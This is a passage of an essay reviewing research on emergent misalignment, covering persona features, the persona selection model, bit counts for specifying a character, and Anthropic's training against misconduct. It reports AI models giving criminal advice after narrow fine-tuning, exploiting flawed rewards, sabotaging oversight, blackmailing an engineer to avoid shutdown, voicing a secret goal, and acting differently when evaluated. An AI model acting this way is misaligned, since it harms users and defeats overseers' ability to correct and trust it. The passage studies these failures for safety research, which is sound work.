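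Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on bad advice causes broad misalignment even more effectively than training on bad code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on the wrong answers in any field, but not after training on correct ones. One copy, trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme.

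Wang and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that favoured inaccurate answers, and the model became misaligned in many of the fields they tried. In its written reasoning it sometimes took on a "bad boy" persona. A reward carries little information, so they concluded that broad misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. About 200 harmless examples completely removed the misalignment caused by the insecure-code training. At 300 tokens per example and 1 bit per token, those examples contain at most 7.5 kB of information.

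*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a different explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's safety training. This is plausible if alignment is as fragile as Ji and colleagues' theorem implies. But Wang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, which erosion of refusal training cannot explain. Erosion may still play some part, because under reinforcement learning the version of o3-mini without safety training became more misaligned than the ordinary one.

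The effects of narrow training do not always spread this far. Models that learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of real coding tasks became more deceptive and sabotaged oversight more often, but they did not become generally malicious. Training on human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

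### What changes inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into a large dictionary of directions, or features, each of which responds to a few kinds of text. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, which gave 2.1 million features, and ranked these by how much more active they became after training on bad advice. They then added each of the top 1,000 to the original model's activity and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. Adding the most powerful, which they call the toxic persona feature, made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Specifying one feature out of 2.1 million takes only about 21 bits of information.

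In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did a similar analysis of four open models. Amplifying single features raised the misalignment of well-behaved models to as much as 62%. They then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for the text most closely linked to these features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

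A dictionary learned from pretraining text can describe a change only in terms of features from that text, so this method could miss a feature that fine-tuning built. The tests that add and subtract features are better evidence, because they show that an existing feature is enough to produce the behaviour, whatever else fine-tuning changed.

Nadaf extracted the relevant directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion parameters, before any harmful training. The model wrote a response and then processed it twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. The response was identical both times, so any difference in the model's activity came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference in each of four unrelated fields, and these directions overlapped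 across fields 657 times as much as random ones would.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad data while removing the shared directions from its activity at every step. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers, compared with 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Removing random directions instead made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. Rebuilding these directions would take little more than the paired descriptions and a script, so specifying the bad character takes little information given this model.

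However, the starting model had already gone through alignment training, and Nadaf notes that the directions might come from there rather than from pretraining. Removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment does not show that the narrow lesson and the broad one can be separated. Nadaf's runs also did not reproduce the original control. Models trained on insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, and those trained with the educational framing gave 4.5% to 8.0%. The expected difference appeared only in the first training step, when insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers about 7% harder than the same code with the educational framing did. A first step on harmless chat also pushed the model that way, slightly more directly than insecure code did, so part of the movement is unrelated to how bad the data is.

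### The persona selection model

A persona is a character, with traits and goals, that a language model can simulate. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all at Anthropic, use personas to explain emergent misalignment, among other things, and credit the underlying idea to earlier writers. In their account, pretraining teaches a model a probability distribution over characters, because predicting what someone will write next requires a model of that person. Alignment training then treats each example as evidence about one character, the Assistant. If an example pairs a question x with an answer y, characters who would answer x with y become more probable and others become less probable. On this view, the Assistant's traits largely determine how the trained model behaves.

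This is a qualified claim about selection. Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant is one consistent character or that its traits explain everything the system does, and they accept that later training can teach new capabilities. For example, no character in the pretraining text knows the format Claude uses to call software tools, so the model has to learn that the Assistant knows it.

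Their evidence from generalisation starts with emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code becomes broadly misaligned. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into code for no stated reason is more likely than most people to be malicious or sarcastic, so training on such code should make those traits more probable. When the user in the training data asks for insecure code, supplying it shows only a willingness to follow instructions, and the broad misalignment disappears. Other results fit the same pattern. A model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and gave the number of American states as 38. Another, trained to respond like the good Terminator of the second film, behaved like the evil one of the first when the prompt gave the year as 1984.

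One of their examples needed no special training. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and wrote the start of its reasoning, an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Nothing in Claude's training would plausibly reward that goal, but it is a stock example in writing about AI takeover.

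Evidence from inside models suggests that alignment training reuses features the base model already has. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work after alignment training, which suggests that most features keep their meaning. The toxic persona feature that Wang and colleagues found also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction they call the Assistant Axis, with the Assistant near one end, close to helpful professionals. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters. This finding is the most direct answer to the doubt about where Nadaf's directions came from, although it concerns a different trait.

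Marks and colleagues note that their evidence may be biased towards selection, because features that a model reuses from pretraining could be easier to interpret than features that alignment training builds. If so, researchers will mostly find the reused ones.

### How many bits a character takes

Treating alignment examples as evidence makes it possible to count how much of it a character needs. Bayes' rule for two rival characters is

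odds after training = odds before training × (probability of the examples under the first character / probability under the second).

The evidence in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the last factor. If the base model gives a character a probability of 1 in 1,000, its odds start at 1 to 999. Raising them to even takes log₂(999), or about 10 bits, and raising the probability to 99% takes 16.6 bits in total.

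Preference labels can quickly supply the roughly 10 bits needed. Suppose the wanted character would agree with each label 75% of the time, and the alternatives would agree half the time. Each label then supplies 0.19 bits on average, so about 53 labels bring the character to even odds. Developers often collect 100,000. Fine-tuning only resembles Bayesian updating, and real examples overlap in what they teach, but 100,000 labels would be enough even if the number needed were 1,000 times higher.

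A critic of the persona selection model argued in an online reply that it could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Careless programmers vastly outnumber saboteurs, so if insecure code had not made language models malicious, supporters could have said that the language model had inferred a careless author. Counting the bits of evidence in the training data partly answers this. Suppose there are 1,000 careless authors for every saboteur, and each training example is twice as likely to come from a saboteur. Ten examples, at one bit each, then cancel the imbalance. Even if each example is only 1% more likely to come from a saboteur, 6,000 examples supply 86 bits, well over the 10 needed. The answer therefore depends on whether the examples look deliberate. A defender pointed out that many do, estimating that about a sixth insert, unprompted, a command that opens a file to every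 user of the computer.

The same arithmetic is also a problem for the persona account. With 86 bits of evidence, the probability of the saboteur character should have risen to nearly 1, yet the model that Betley and colleagues trained gave misaligned answers in only 6% of samples on the registered questions. The 6,000 examples may repeat much of the same evidence, or much of the probability may have gone to characters that are bad only at code. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character will account for all of the model's behaviour.

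The count does explain another finding, that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to the training task. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites other researchers' work arguing this. Suppose the base model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a character that gives bad advice on everything, and 1 in a million to one that gives bad advice only on medicine. Bad medical advice is equally probable under both, so training on it leaves the broad character 1,000 times more likely. Reversing that takes 10 bits of evidence from outside medicine, which may be why a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour.

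*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* rejects explanations that treat models as people, and proposes instead that emergent misalignment depends on how similar the training data are to other data in the model's internal representations. The two kinds of explanation disagree about mechanism, but much less about whether the change is selected. If similarity within the base model determines how far fine-tuning generalizes, pretraining has still settled most of the outcome before fine-tuning starts.

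If a character doesn't appear in the base model's training data, alignment training has to specify it trait by trait. Suppose a developer wants 20 traits, and the base model treats each as independently equally likely to be present or absent. Each trait then takes one bit, so 20 bits are enough to specify a combination that probably describes nobody in any text. Real traits are correlated. If the model assigns a trait a probability of 90% given the others, specifying that trait takes 0.15 bits and specifying its opposite takes 3.3 bits. A character with 17 expected traits and 3 surprising ones therefore takes about 12.5 bits.

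Anthropic wants Claude to have some traits that are rare in fiction. Marks and colleagues list examples, including comfort with being switched off and the ability to coordinate with many copies of itself.

A list of traits doesn't specify which one prevails when they conflict. Ranking 20 traits takes log₂(20!), or 61 bits. If the right ranking depended on the situation, and there were 1,000 kinds of situation with unrelated rankings, specifying them all would take about 7.6 kB. The theoretical maximum for 100,000 preference labels is 12.5 kB, but at 0.19 bits each they carry about 2.4 kB, roughly a third of what the rankings need. Training of ordinary size can therefore specify a new combination of familiar traits, but it may well not specify how that character should act in every kind of conflict, and the base model has to supply the rest.

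These counts are low because the base model already has a concept for every trait. Training selects the traits and combines them in a new way, so such a character is an example of recombination. If the base model had no concept of comfort with being switched off, the training data would also have to supply that concept, and nobody has measured how much that would add to the counts.

### What the persona account struggles to explain

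Some model behaviour does not look like that of any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. Models with advanced mathematical skills have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Researchers have also found meaningless strings of words that make a model comply with harmful requests, and it is hard to see why reading them would make a sensible character more willing to help. Marks and colleagues reply that in such cases the model is simulating the Assistant badly, as a weak author might write a clever character badly. That may be right, but if any strange behaviour can count as bad simulation, none of it can refute the theory.

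Marks and colleagues discuss two other findings that suggest alignment training changes more than the choice of character. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue, rather than reply to, a message from a user who was about to flip a coin to choose between a task the model likes and one it strongly dislikes. The model gave the outcome it liked a probability of 88% and the other 1%, while its base model usually gave each about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had affected the model's prediction of the user's text. In the second, other researchers compared base models with their aligned versions and found some features that exist only after alignment training. These made up less than 1% of features in one study, but they concern refusals, false information and questions about the model's emotions, which are central to an assistant's conduct. Marks and colleagues accept that the model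 learned something new there but leave open how much.

They also describe how a model could become dishonest even if none of the characters it plays is dishonest. Suppose a base model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to be well informed but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies. Or it could learn to play Alice on most questions and switch to Bob when someone mentions the Olympics. Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, so he isn't lying, but the system as a whole deceives its users. Both characters came from pretraining, and the switch between them could be very small. Selecting existing characters can therefore produce a disposition that none of them has.

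Critics online questioned the distinction between selecting a character and changing one. Under the theory, later training can add capabilities to the Assistant, and one commenter asked why it could not add propensities too. If it can, the theory no longer rules out building a character through training. Another commenter suggested that GPT-4o had learned from later training how to keep users engaged, in ways that probably had no precedent in the pretraining text.

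A third criticism is that heavy reinforcement learning may keep the same Assistant but gradually shift the meaning of its traits, so that "honest" comes to allow convenient phrasing and then outright omissions. Each shift would be small and would favour something the current model already does fairly often, so each would look like selection. Together, though, a long run of such selections could build a character to which the base model gave almost no probability. If 40 such changes each have even odds, a single sample would almost never contain all of them, but rewards can fix them one at a time in about 80 samples.

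Marks and colleagues expect this pressure to grow. They note that AlphaZero acquired goal-directed skill from random weights, with no characters to draw on, and that longer reinforcement learning gives language models more chance to do the same. But they think a language model will usually reuse its ability to simulate characters, because that is the easiest way to fit training data made of conversations. Marks and colleagues did not notice personas becoming a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, though they describe this as an impression rather than a measurement.

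Other forum writers argued that a model that reinforcement learning made far more capable than any human would have to extrapolate what a superintelligent Claude would value, since pretraining text contains no real superintelligent agents. One reply was that values need not depend so closely on intelligence, since people of very different abilities can all be compassionate. Nobody can test this directly yet, but the disagreement, like premise 3, is about how much of a character comes from pretraining once later training has become large.

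### Teaching a model about a new character

Developers can also give a model new material to select from. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they generate documents that present a character or a fact as real, then train the model on them as they would on pretraining text. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of a statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents stating that it adds type hints (labels for the kind of data a program expects) to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added them when the prompt stated or implied that it was being evaluated.

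In both cases the base model already had the abilities that the documents described. It could write German and type hints, and presumably represented in some form what an evaluation is. Training linked Pangolin to German and evaluations to type hints. Choosing one language out of 100 takes 6.6 bits, so the link to German contains very little information, even though the documents that taught it were much longer. But nobody could have selected that link from the base model, because Pangolin had no language before training.

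Anthropic applies the method to Claude's character. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave, and on fictional stories about AI systems behaving well. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations. The test placed the model in a fictional company that was about to shut it down and gave it the means to blackmail an engineer. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19% with a large set of documents that emphasized the stories. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

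Anthropic's researchers expected training on documents to work partly because a detailed picture of a character lets later training on a few of its traits bring out the rest. They had seen this in an earlier auditing game, in which teams tried to uncover an objective that colleagues had trained into a model. If this is how it works, the documents supply the many bits that tie the traits together, and the later examples need only a few bits to pick out the character. The final stage would then look like selection, even though training had built the character shortly before. A small alignment set is therefore weak evidence that a character comes from ordinary pretraining, unless researchers also know which documents the developers added to the training data.

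In tests of factual recall, models that learned the constitution from documents did better than models that learned the same content from question-and-answer conversations. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model learns facts mostly from documents, and that answering unfamiliar questions in conversation may teach it that the Assistant makes things up.

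### Reasons and demonstrations

The same team compared several ways of stopping Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in such scenarios. They measured its average rate of misconduct over three tests that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The obvious approach was to generate thousands of similar scenarios and train the model on responses that avoided misconduct.

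| Training data | Tokens | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of correct conduct barely helped. Adding the Assistant's explanation of why it would not misbehave helped far more. In the most efficient training set, a user describes a difficult choice, such as whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the Assistant gives thoughtful advice. The model faces no temptation in these examples, which makes them very different from the tests, where it is under pressure itself and has to act.

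The number of bits does not predict these results. At 1 bit per token, the larger set of temptations supplies up to 10.6 MB and the advice only 375 kB, yet they worked equally well. The persona account offers a reason. Many different characters would decline to blackmail someone in a given case, including a timid one and one that never noticed the opportunity, so seeing the Assistant decline does little to identify its character. An explanation of why it declined rules out most of them. Most of the bits in the larger set presumably describe details of the scenarios that are not evidence about character.

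Claude Sonnet 4 drafted both the dilemmas and the advice, then rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without this rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19%. As with labels that a model produces for its own training, the advice could contain no more outside information than the constitution and the researchers' instructions supplied. The model could already give the better advice when shown the constitution, and training taught it to reason that way without the text and to apply that reasoning to its own conduct. This is strong evidence that the base model and Claude's earlier training supplied most of the ability. The change was not pure selection, though, because the constitution described the behaviour that the researchers wanted.

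The two approaches also differed outside the three tests. On an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers many kinds of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice did best overall. The models trained only on temptations did worse, even though the larger set of temptations had reduced misconduct on the three tests to the same level. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. Anthropic trained it on the synthetic temptations, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Character training can therefore suppress a behaviour in one setting without changing the disposition that produced it.

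Kutasov and colleagues put versions of a smaller model, trained with and without the constitution documents, through reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. The gains from the documents lasted, and the alignment of all the versions kept improving. This is some evidence against the view that alignment training is a thin layer that later training removes, but the later training here also rewarded good behaviour. The team does not claim that its methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards in an environment that encourages it. All these results come from one company's tests of its own models, and the team cannot fully explain why documents work better than conversations.

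They also found signs that the new character had not fully replaced what was there before. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good conduct depended on the name. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. Adding high-quality conversations about values did not remove this gap, and it was still there in Claude Opus 4.5.
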